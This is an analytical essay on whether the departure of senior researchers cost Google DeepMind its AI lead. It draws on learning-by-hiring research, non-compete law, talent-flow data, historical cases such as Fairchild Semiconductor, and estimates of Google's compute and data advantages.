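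If Shazeer had stayed at Google, OpenAI might still have learned some of what he knew from other people it hired. In the year to August 2026, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki figures reported by Nolan. Many of them probably knew about Gemini, and some probably knew the same things as Shazeer. Google would have had to retain nearly all of them, and prevent leaks, to keep its methods from these three companies. Sernau's memo, for example, got out because someone posted it on a public chat server.

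OpenAI also had less to learn from Google in 2026 because its best models already outranked Google's when Shazeer arrived. Some of what he knew would have been hard to use anyway, since Google's engineers design their training methods around TPUs and internal software. But a laboratory that leads overall can still struggle with a problem that a competitor has solved. Shazeer could save OpenAI a great deal of money just by telling colleagues which approaches weren't worth trying.

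### Studies of learning by hiring

Researchers who study companies call it "learning by hiring" when a firm gains technical knowledge by recruiting people who worked elsewhere. The classic studies tracked this through patent citations. A patent lists earlier patents relevant to the invention, so the citations roughly show who built on whose work.

Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut (1999) traced citations to important semiconductor patents. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, later inventors were especially likely to build on inventions made nearby, and the movement of patent holders between local firms helped explain this pattern. Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu (2003) followed engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to learn from an engineer when the engineer's expertise was far from its own, when the engineer worked outside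 its core technology, and when the company was less set in its technical habits.

If this holds for AI, it weakens the popular idea of OpenAI learning Google's secrets by hiring an expert on language models, since language models are OpenAI's core technology. Anthropic might learn more from John Jumper, whose best-known work is on proteins. However, semiconductor engineers and AI researchers work differently. Patents are also public documents, so citations to them are evidence that people help companies use published knowledge, but weaker evidence that they pass on secrets.

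Two recent studies look at AI workers directly. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace where 3,502 listed American companies had hired their AI staff from. They scored each company by the average share of AI workers at those firms, weighted by how many people each firm had supplied. A company that hired three people from a firm where 10% of the staff worked on AI, and one from a firm where 2% did, would score 8%. They then compared companies in the same industry and year, allowing for differences in materials, capital and labour. Companies with twice the score had slightly higher sales, by roughly a third of one percent.

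Wang and colleagues call the effect two to three times larger than the equivalent for ordinary IT workers, but only because they adjust for the size of the workforce. Without that adjustment, the effect was about 0.5% for AI workers and 2–3% for IT workers. AI workers made up only about 0.2% of employees, compared with about 2% for IT workers, so the effect per worker was larger for AI.

They also found that hiring from "flat" organisations, those with few levels of management, brought greater benefits, and that the basic effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for this. But their measure of flatness is odd because it depends heavily on company size. They divided a firm's total number of employees by its number of management levels, and they counted at most twelve levels. A company with 120,000 employees therefore can't score below 10,000, while a startup with 50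 can't score above 50. The result may mostly reflect the benefits of hiring from large companies. Google would count as very flat on this measure.

The second study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia between 2010 and 2022. The researchers scored companies using PageRank, the method Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A company scored highly if it recruited AI workers from other high-scoring companies. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference between companies, its market-based value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for the size of its workforce and its assets. The researchers also compared 136 companies whose scores had risen sharply with similar companies whose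 scores had not, and found that the first group's value was about 10% higher afterwards. The evidence for higher earnings was weaker.

These correlations can't show that knowledge moved. A company with good prospects attracts both investors and skilled applicants, so its value and its recruitment may rise together even if the new employees teach it nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and add that financial results don't directly measure the transfer of knowledge. Wang and colleagues tried to address the problem by using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses. Stricter enforcement makes it harder to change jobs, and the hiring company doesn't control it. The estimated effect was still positive, but it was so much larger than their earlier estimate that they drew conclusions only from its direction.

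If a company improves after hiring someone from Google, even a perfect experiment of this kind couldn't use sales figures to separate the effect of what the person learned at Google from that of the person's own ability. Both studies also include only listed companies, so they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic. They make it plausible that companies learn by hiring, but they don't show how much Google's main rivals learned from Google.

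### What employers can legally prevent

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In both California and Britain, researchers who leave Google may not take its files or give its secret methods to a new employer. The law works best when there are files to use as evidence. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Alphabet, sued Uber, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million.

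Courts let departing workers use their general skill and experience, and a sense of which experiments are worth running mostly falls into that category. A record of failed experiments can count as a trade secret in the United States, but Google would struggle to prove that OpenAI skipped an experiment because a former Google employee knew it would fail.

A non-compete clause avoids this difficulty by keeping the person away from all competitors for a time. California bans such clauses, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that credits the ban with helping technology workers change jobs and helping Silicon Valley grow. California's courts also refuse to bar someone from a job merely because it would be hard to do without using a former employer's secrets. Google therefore had no legal way to stop its Californian researchers from joining a rival or starting one.

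DeepMind is based in London, where it has more power over departing staff. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), around five million British workers have non-compete clauses, and English courts will enforce one if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Workers may obey even a clause that is too broad to enforce, for fear of legal trouble, as Wiggin's *Non-Compete Clauses* notes. DeepMind has used its clauses to keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defended the clauses as standard.

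Many technical details go out of date within a year. Google's best model gained about 18 points on the Capabilities Index between May 2024 and March 2025, so a researcher who sat out those months under a non-compete clause would have returned with knowledge of a much weaker system. Good judgement stays useful for longer, and the clause only delays a rival from benefiting from it.

Britain may soon restrict non-compete clauses. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former DeepMind employees, published a letter from 20 founders calling for an end to them, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian report, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*. On October 9 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced that the government would legislate so that non-competes no longer acted as a "drag on innovation". Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete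 Clauses*, noted that the announcement gave no details, and employers learned little more from the Budget later that month, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

A ban on non-competes might change less than the founders hope. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects employers to use gardening leave more, paying people who have resigned but keeping them away from work until their notice period ends. If DeepMind mainly wants to delay its competitors, a long notice period would work almost as well as a non-compete.

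## The argument that departures eroded Google's lead

The claim that departing researchers cost Google its lead rests on four premises:

1. Google had a lead to lose.
2. The researchers who left knew things that few other people knew.
3. Rivals advanced because they gained that knowledge.
4. Google could not replace what it lost.

Critics have to show that Google had a lead and that the researchers who left had scarce knowledge. They then have to show either that rivals used that knowledge or that Google could not replace it. Either is enough because a lead can shrink when a rival speeds up or when Google slows down. If a researcher tells OpenAI how Google trains Gemini, Google's lead narrows even though everyone still at Google knows as much as before, and Google can't undo this by hiring. If a researcher leaves to start a biotechnology company, as Jakob Uszkoreit did, no competitor learns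 anything, but Google still loses the work that person would have done.

The evidence for the first premise is strong for research, but the evidence for capability before 2025 is thin. Leads have become so short that losing first place since then needs no special explanation. But critics do have to explain why Google did not regain it during the spring and summer of 2026.

### What the leavers knew

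Google's behaviour suggests that it considers some researchers very hard to replace. Kahn reports that it has given leading DeepMind staff special stock options that vest sooner than usual, to fend off offers from Meta and others. Its shares also fell by more than 5% on the Monday after Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced that they were leaving. But neither fact shows how much of the researchers' value lay in what they already knew. Laboratories may bid for a researcher because they want that person's future work, and stock markets were falling worldwide around that time.

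A better test would remove star researchers at random and see what happened to their collaborators. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) came close by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. A sudden death, unlike a resignation, can't be a reaction to a laboratory's troubles. The study compared the stars' coauthors with similar scientists whose own star collaborators had lived. After a death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Each star had about 47 coauthors, so the field lost roughly the output of two to four average coauthors on top of the star's own work.

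The fall was steeper for coauthors who worked on closely related topics. It was not significantly steeper for close or recent collaborators, who should have suffered most if the problem was the loss of the scientist's labor. Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

This supports the critics' claim that losing a star can lower the output of people who stay. But a company can reassign people or change its plans in ways that a loose network of coauthors at different universities can't. The decline also showed up only several years after a death, according to MIT News, which covered an early version of the study. If resignations from Google work the same way, those of 2021 to 2023 could have weakened its models in 2025 and 2026, but those of June 2026 can't explain its troubles that summer.

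Losing a star may also make room for other people. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the fields of 452 life scientists who died early. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more articles in the field afterwards, and those extra articles were unusually likely to be highly cited. Many of these scientists were new to the subject. A company could benefit in the same way, but only if its managers gave the newcomers the freedom and computing power to try something different.

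A team can lose its shared knowledge even when its members stay with the company. Rivals were recruiting from the AlphaFold2 team, and by August 2026, 13 of the paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind, by Zeki Data's count. But the Financial Times, cited by Nolan, had reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work during the previous year, including Gemini, fusion and enzyme design.

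### What rivals gained

Far more people move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. Fortune (2025) reported that the venture capital firm SignalFire put the ratio at almost 11 to 1. A year later, Anthropic was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, accounting for 25% of them in Zeki's figures. Its best models had also overtaken Google's by then, as one would expect if the critics were right.

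Meta is a problem for that argument because it hired more of the leavers than OpenAI did but is not on Kahn's June 2026 list of companies with models ranked above Google's. The list includes Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories that are not among the three biggest destinations for DeepMind's leavers. Hiring from DeepMind is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for overtaking Google. Meta's case isn't decisive, because someone who joined in the spring could have done little for a model released by June, but it shows how easily one can read too much into Anthropic's success.

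Employers sometimes suspect rivals of using recruitment to collect secrets. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to draw confidential information out of job candidates. The allegation is unproven and concerns Apple's secrets rather than Google's.

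Knowledge can also flow back to the company that lost the employee. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, studied 154 semiconductor companies and 450 job changes by inventors between 1980 and 1994. After an inventor moved to a company in another region, the old employer cited the new employer's patents about 25% more often than it otherwise would have. This estimate accounts for alliances between the two companies and for hiring in the opposite direction. Corredoira and Rosenkopf suggest that former colleagues keep talking, and that the people who stayed start paying attention to the company their friend has joined.

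Corredoira and Rosenkopf found no significant effect when both companies were in the same region, probably because neighbours already had other ways of hearing about each other's work. A DeepMind researcher's move from London to San Francisco resembles the long-distance case, but a move there from Google's headquarters in Mountain View does not. Even over long distances, the effect is probably weaker in AI now than it was in semiconductors. Chip companies had to describe their inventions publicly to patent them, but frontier laboratories keep most of their methods secret, so a Google researcher who becomes interested in Anthropic's work will find little published about it. Friends at the two companies may still talk, but they risk a lawsuit if they reveal secret methods.

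### Zeki Data's count of arrivals and departures

Zeki has the most detailed figures on whether Google is replacing the people who leave. In August 2026 it used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. It may have missed people who reveal little about their work online. Zeki sells this kind of information, and Zeki Data (2025) advertised its records as the most accurate ever created, so it has a commercial interest in striking results.

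In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these jobs for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that ratio had fallen to about 2. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic, according to Nolan.

The first and last figures in DeepMind's series both have problems. Google merged Brain into DeepMind in April 2023, and if Zeki counted any of Brain's staff as new arrivals, the starting figure of 12 is too high. Zeki compiled its data about halfway through the third quarter of 2026, so a few resignations could have changed the final figure considerably. Still, a fall from 12 to 2 is too large to dismiss for these reasons alone.

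The fall is harder to interpret, because the ratio depends on how fast a company is growing as well as on how many people leave. Suppose two laboratories each lose 5% of their staff in a year. One grows by 27%, DeepMind's recent annual rate, so for every 100 employees it must hire 32 people to replace 5 and add 27. Its ratio is 6.4. The other grows by 152%, Anthropic's rate, so it must hire 157 people for every 5 who leave, a ratio of about 31. Employees are equally likely to leave either laboratory, but the ratio makes the second look almost five times better at keeping them.

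DeepMind's ratio could therefore have fallen because it was hiring fewer people, even if its staff were no more likely to leave. That would make Zeki's figures consistent with Google's reply to its critics. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, Google said that a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of its AI job offers are accepted.

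Google didn't say how many people left or how many offers it made. Its attrition figure covers only the period through the end of June, before Jeff Dean and several other senior researchers left, and it gives the departure of a Nobel laureate the same weight as that of a junior engineer. The acceptance rate is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can persuade nine out of ten candidates to join even if the people it most wants never apply.

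Zeki's figures for Europe, the Middle East and Africa show DeepMind's share of hires falling from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, while Mistral and Anthropic gained the most. But a company's share can fall because other companies hire more. Hiring across the industry grew by about 23% a year. If hiring in the region grew at the same rate, it rose by about 86% over three years, and DeepMind's own hires fell by about 30%, a serious decline but about half as steep as the 62% fall in its share.

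### The "net loss" in language models

Zeki also found what Nolan calls a net loss in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over twelve months but 15.6% of those who joined, so DeepMind may have ended the year with fewer of them.

It probably ended the year with more. The two percentages describe groups of different sizes, because about two people joined for every one who left. For every 100 leavers there were about 200 joiners:

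specialists leaving: 19.2% × 100 ≈ 19

specialists joining: 15.6% × 200 ≈ 31

DeepMind therefore had a net gain of about 12 language-model and multimodal specialists for every 100 people who left. Their number would have fallen only if DeepMind had hired fewer than 1.23 people per leaver (19.2 divided by 15.6). The ratio of 2 hires per leaver comes from the latest quarter alone, and the gain was larger if the ratio was higher earlier in the year.

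However, language-model specialists may have become a slightly smaller share of DeepMind's staff, even as their number grew. In this example, the total staff grows by 100, and 12 of the additional people are specialists. That would lower the specialists' share if they already made up more than 12% of the staff, which seems likely at a laboratory whose main product is Gemini.

Critics can reply that 31 newcomers may not be worth 19 veterans. An engineer who has already rescued a failing Gemini training run may be worth several who haven't, and a head count doesn't show whether DeepMind lost more such engineers than it hired. Settling the question would require figures on seniority or, better still, on who had worked on which models.

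### Lessons from law firms and disk drives

In several other industries, researchers have studied how departures affect source firms, the companies that workers leave. Many found that departures hurt these firms, though the damage often faded.

Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, followed 513 law firms in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. When a lawyer left to found a new firm, the old firm's risk of failing rose more than fourfold and then gradually declined. In his model, t years after the departure, the usual risk is multiplied by

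e^(1.41 − 0.10t)

The old firm's risk was about 4.1 times the usual level at first, 2.5 times after five years, and back to the usual level after fourteen. The risk was greater when the two firms did similar work. It was about 1.5 times the usual level if they shared less than a quarter of their practice areas, and around seven times if they shared more than half.

If this pattern applies to AI, researchers who leave to build rival language models would hurt Google much more than those who move into biotechnology. The effect is unlikely to be as large, though. A typical firm in the study had about four partners, so one resignation could remove a quarter of them, and clients often follow their lawyer. Google has thousands of researchers, and its search users won't switch to OpenAI because Shazeer did. Phillips found that ordinary departures of the most senior partners hurt small and average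 firms but slightly helped large ones. But when one of these partners left to start a new firm, he found no clear sign that the old firm's size protected it.

Benjamin Campbell and colleagues (2012), who also studied law firms, found that employees did their former firms more harm by starting new firms than by joining established ones. According to Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl (2022), in *High-Performer Mobility to Entrepreneurship and Parent-Firm Performance*, Campbell's team explained this by the ablest employees' ability to rebuild complementary assets in a firm of their own. These assets are the things a firm needs, besides an idea or expertise, to make money. A new law firm needs little more than lawyers, clients and an office, but a frontier laboratory needs an enormous number of chips. Unlike in law, a researcher with knowledge of Gemini could therefore do Google more immediate harm by joining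 an established rival such as OpenAI than by founding a company.

Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl studied a far larger sample, 30,911 Danish firms across the private sector between 2000 and 2013. They counted anyone in the top quarter of a firm's earners as a high performer. Firms that lost more high performers had lower sales and were less likely to survive. Whether the leavers joined a startup in the same industry made no further difference to survival on average, but it did when they had worked at the old firm for a long time, presumably because they had learned more there that they could reuse.

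High earners who left for such startups had spent about five years with their old employers. Dean had been at Google for 27 years and David Silver at DeepMind for nearly 13, so by this measure Google has lost the sort of people whose departure does extra damage. The Danish researchers could observe what happened to firms afterwards but not what anyone had learned, and they acknowledge that long-serving employees may simply be harder to replace.

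The most encouraging evidence for Google comes from a study of hard disk drive makers. McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee (2009), in *A Good Riddance?*, measured companies' technology rather than their survival, which makes their study more relevant to a capability lead. Companies whose former employees founded technically advanced startups did worse at first but eventually outperformed companies that had produced no startups. The researchers suggest that competition from former employees pushed established companies to adapt, and that a successful startup made its founders' old employer more attractive to recruits. ChatGPT put some of this competitive pressure on Google, which merged its laboratories within five months of the launch. The recruiting benefit is harder to see, since DeepMind's share of European hires has been falling.

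### Fairchild and its offshoots

Fairchild Semiconductor is probably the best-known technology company to have lost its position to former employees. Robert Noyce, one of the eight people who founded it in 1957, co-invented the integrated circuit. Dozens of Silicon Valley companies, including Intel and AMD, trace their roots to Fairchild, according to the company's *History of Fairchild*.

According to the Computer History Museum, Fairchild's general manager, Charles Sporck, and a team of his colleagues left in 1967 to run National Semiconductor, a smaller rival, after the investors who had bought it hired them. Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild the following year to found Intel, which became the world's largest chipmaker. National Semiconductor bought Fairchild in 1987. The museum estimates that Fairchild was never worth more than $2.5 billion, while its surviving offshoots are worth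 over $2 trillion.

Those two numbers are a poor measure of what Fairchild lost. One is a single company's highest value, and the other is the combined value of many companies decades later, after personal computers and mobile phones had created markets that Fairchild might never have entered. But Fairchild did lose its lead to people who had worked there.

It is harder to say why they left. Fairchild was already in decline when Noyce and Moore resigned. Berlin (2011), in *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968*, traces that decline partly to breakdowns in communication and poor decisions by its parent company. The parent spent Fairchild's profits on unsuccessful ventures elsewhere. It also offered employees stock options late and at a price that made them nearly worthless, when a startup could offer options at 50 cents.

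Fairchild had also been slow to take up the MOS transistor, which later became the basis of almost all computer chips. It had no plans to develop one until it hired the physicist Frank Wanlass in 1962. According to EEJournal, the company was busy making its existing products reliable, and no customer was asking for MOS transistors. Google's late start on coding agents, AI systems that write and test software over long tasks, looks similar. A DeepMind employee who worked on training models told Axios that Google had not made coding agents a priority while it was racing to defend its search business from ChatGPT.

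The two companies' finances are not comparable. Fairchild's parent took profits out of the semiconductor business, whereas Alphabet spends more on AI each year than most companies are worth. Google can also offer its employees valuable shares. Fairchild's history is good evidence that former employees can overtake a research leader, but it is weaker evidence that Google could have prevented this just by keeping its researchers, because Fairchild's managers had given their best people good reasons to leave.

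### Departures as symptom or cause

Bureaucracy, caution, the late start on coding agents and low morale could each have reduced Google's lead and driven researchers away. If they did both, Google would have lost researchers and its lead at about the same time even if the departures had done no harm.

Complaints about Google's bureaucracy and caution are older than most of the well-known departures. According to Kahn, Shazeer probably wrote an anonymous memo, before he first left in 2021, arguing that Google had become too bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse to beat nimbler rivals. Current and former employees described the same problems to Kahn in 2026. Alphabet's defenders reply that a profitable company with billions of users can't take the risks a startup can. Shazeer's return in 2024 evidently didn't end the complaints, even though he helped lead Gemini for nearly two years.

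The mistake over coding agents is even harder to blame on the best-known departures of 2026, because by one engineer's account it happened while those researchers were all still at Google. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was supposed to restore Google's position, was due in June 2026, and Google must have made most of the important decisions about it before Shazeer, Jumper or Dean resigned. Their departures may have delayed it further or hurt later models.

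Low morale is harder to fit into this argument. About half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that it was contributing to delays in releasing models. Some attributed it to always feeling a step behind competitors. Others blamed an agreement Google made with the Pentagon in April 2026. Alex Turner, a research scientist, resigned over the company's military contracts. Google denied that low morale was holding back its models or that many people were leaving over the contract.

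Departures can be a cause of low morale as well as a result of it. When a respected colleague leaves, the others may wonder what that person knows about the company's prospects, and someone has to take over the unfinished work. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that unusually large numbers of DeepMind researchers were setting up companies "and bringing some of their friends with them". Google could therefore lose a whole team over a problem that made one senior researcher leave.

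Google may have lost some researchers because of the same changes that helped it catch up. After the 2023 merger, DeepMind concentrated more of its staff on Gemini, and two and a half years later Google had the best model on both major indexes. But many researchers had joined to do open-ended science. A former engineer told Nolan that people who arrived before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". If the reorganisation improved Gemini and also drove these people away, Google could not have kept them all without giving up some of the improvement.

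People may also leave companies that are doing well. Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl tested the idea that employees leave a "sinking ship" and found that growing firms lost more high performers to startups in the same industry, perhaps because their staff saw more opportunities and found it easier to raise money. Their results for departures overall were inconclusive. The startup finding fits Silver, who left to start a company, better than Jumper, who left for a rival that had moved ahead.

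Other laboratories have lost important people too. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four of its co-founders within a year, and several of Meta's most expensive recruits soon left, according to Axios. The most useful comparison is OpenAI, which held first place through most of 2023, two years after Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Losing a group of senior researchers therefore need not set a laboratory back quickly, although Anthropic was the company that eventually passed OpenAI.

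The critics' best evidence that a single person mattered is the timing of Shazeer's moves. He left in 2021, and Google trailed OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. He returned in August 2024, and seven months later Google had the top model on the Capabilities Index. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had already passed the original GPT-4 in May 2024, so Google's recovery began without him. The merger and a large increase in spending also happened in the same period. His last move, to OpenAI, doesn't fit the pattern, because Google had fallen behind again before he left.

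### Whether Google would have released a chatbot earlier

If Shazeer and De Freitas had stayed in 2021, the outcome would have depended on why they stayed. Google would probably have launched nothing sooner if they had stayed despite their frustration while the company still refused to release LaMDA. If Google had kept them by agreeing to a release, it could have beaten ChatGPT to market by a year or more, but managers could have made the same decision after the two men left.

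Google's response to ChatGPT also suggests that it had lacked the willingness to release a chatbot rather than the people to build one. It announced Bard without Shazeer or De Freitas a little over two months after ChatGPT launched, once its managers had come to see caution as riskier than a release.

The two researchers might well have made Bard better. Character.ai quickly attracted a large following, so they clearly knew how to build a chatbot that people enjoyed. But Bard would still have depended on Google's language models, which then trailed GPT-4, and closing that gap required more than two people's skill at making chatbots.

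Google might also have started work on agents earlier if Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar had stayed. Their startup, Adept, set out to build AI that could operate other software years before Google's staff complained that the company had neglected coding agents. But Adept never became a leader in the field, and at Google the two would have had to win the same arguments over priorities that Shazeer had lost.

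Ilya Sutskever's departure in 2015 could have mattered more than any of these, because it affected the competition Google faced. Keeping LaMDA private did Google little harm as long as nobody else offered the public anything like it. If OpenAI had been slower to develop its language models without Sutskever, ChatGPT would have come later, and Google's caution would have hurt it less. This argument assumes that Sutskever's colleagues at OpenAI would have been slower to adopt the Transformer without him, but not that Google would have released anything sooner.

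## The argument that compute, data and rehiring preserved Google's position

Google's defenders can accept that it lost exceptional people. They argue that a frontier model depends mainly on compute, data and other resources that researchers can't take to a new job, that Google has more of these than almost any competitor, and that it can replace the people who leave or pay them to come back. If all three claims are right, the departures hurt Google much less than the headlines suggested.

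### Complementary assets

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece explained why other companies often make more money from an invention than its inventor does. To profit from an invention, a company usually also needs complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force and repair staff. Teece argued that if competitors can easily copy the invention, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the assets that are hard to get.

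One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. The machine was complicated, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was poorly placed to provide. General Electric already sold equipment to those hospitals. EMI lost the market lead within six years and left the business within eight, although its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

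Google's defenders would compare it to General Electric, which profited from the CT scanner, while critics compare it to EMI, which invented the scanner but lost the market to other companies. Anyone could copy the Transformer once Google had published it, so on Teece's theory the profits should go to the companies with chips, data and customers. Google has all three, and it can profit from ideas its former employees have elsewhere.

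But Teece also separated generic assets, which any company can buy or rent, from specialised ones, which have to suit a particular invention. EMI could not have rented General Electric's sales force, but compute is more generic than Google's defenders tend to assume. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, including Google.

### Google's chips

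Epoch AI compares companies' compute by converting every chip into an equivalent number of H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, based on how many simple calculations it can do per second. One of Google's latest TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion is approximate because it leaves out differences in memory and software.

Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). No other company owned as much. About three quarters of Google's total came from TPUs.

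Google's own researchers can use only part of this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out the estimate step by step. About 69% of the chips were up and running, the equivalent of 3.42 million H100s. Alphabet's finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents computers and software to other companies. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of the Cloud half served DeepMind, because business customers run Gemini there, and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half. Search, advertising and the rest of the company used what remained. DeepMind's share was therefore

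0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

and its compute was about 46% of 3.42 million, or 1.6 million H100s. The two guesses could easily be wrong, so Epoch AI gives a wide range. Its estimates for the five largest American developers at the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents, are as follows.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
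| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Google owns far more chips than its competitors, but DeepMind has only a slight lead over other laboratories in the chips it can use. A year earlier, it probably had no real lead over OpenAI, as each had around 400,000 chips. Google does have the "full stack" that Hassabis described, but Gemini has to share it with Google's search engine, advertising business and cloud customers.

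DeepMind may have more compute for research than the table suggests. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its users. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion that year on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Google also gets more compute per dollar because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI therefore considers it quite plausible that DeepMind had more research compute than OpenAI. That would be a useful advantage, but a much smaller one than Google's ownership of a quarter of the world's compute seems to imply.

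### Money, data and users

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres, chips and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that the company expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. This comparison overstates Google's advantage, because Alphabet is buying equipment that will last for years, some of it for Cloud customers, while OpenAI mostly rents its compute.

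By the autumn of 2026, Google also needed investors' patience to pay for AI, which weakened the usual argument that it can fund AI from its search profits while its rivals depend on investors. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. It had raised $84.8 billion in June by selling shares, including $10 billion worth to Berkshire Hathaway. Its commitments to future spending came to $1.08 trillion, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet still made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the quarter, and few companies could have raised as much money as easily as it did in June.

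The value of Google's data is harder to judge. Google owns YouTube, keeps a copy of much of the web for its search engine and can see what billions of people search for. But rivals can collect most of the public text themselves, and The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train its models. The data that only Google holds is mainly private, such as people's emails, and Google would take a large legal and commercial risk by training on it freely.

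The most useful data for coding agents may be records of developers working with them. Google's huge audience helps less here, because everyday requests to Gemini, such as those for recipes, provide little data on how to repair a large software project. In July 2026, none of Google's models were among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, according to Axios.

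Google's clearest advantage is distribution. The Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year and passed 1 billion (Rijo, 2026). Much of that growth came while Google's models trailed those of its rivals. Kahn suggested that distribution would probably be enough to sustain Google as long as its technology roughly matched its competitors', and the app's growth supports this. However, growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and some investors worry that AI is eating into the search business that funds the rest of the company.

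### Compute and "secret sauce"

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tested the claim that compute matters more than a company's private know-how. They compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

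They explained each score by four things: the model's training compute, the period in which it came out, the company that made it, and whatever was left over. The period stands for progress that the whole field shared. The company effect is the "secret sauce", meaning anything that lets one developer regularly get better results than another from the same compute. In simplified form, their equation is

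ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

where p is the share of questions the model gets right, after an adjustment for guessing. The left side is the log-odds, a way of stretching the scale near 0% and 100%, where further changes are harder to achieve. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, and training compute rose about 5,000-fold. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company know-how 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient even by OpenAI's standards. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They concluded that no company is likely to stay dominant without better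 access to compute than its rivals.

This is good evidence for the defenders' first claim, but compute can explain most of the progress between 2023 and 2025 without explaining who was ahead in 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all increased their compute enormously. When competitors have similar amounts of compute, it can't account for much of the difference between them, so the other terms in the equation must account for most of it.

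If one company's model scores 80%, the equation predicts that another company's model trained with twice as much compute would score about 83.5%, all else being equal. The study's separate estimate for large models from major developers gives only about 82%. By contrast, the efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles within the same company was equivalent to a 41-fold difference in compute, enough to separate a score of 80% from one of 53%.

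Part of that variation comes from specialised models not designed to do well on a general exam, and the spread among flagship models is probably smaller. A laboratory still seems to gain much more from good decisions about a model than from doubling its compute. The experienced researchers who leave Google are the people who make those decisions.

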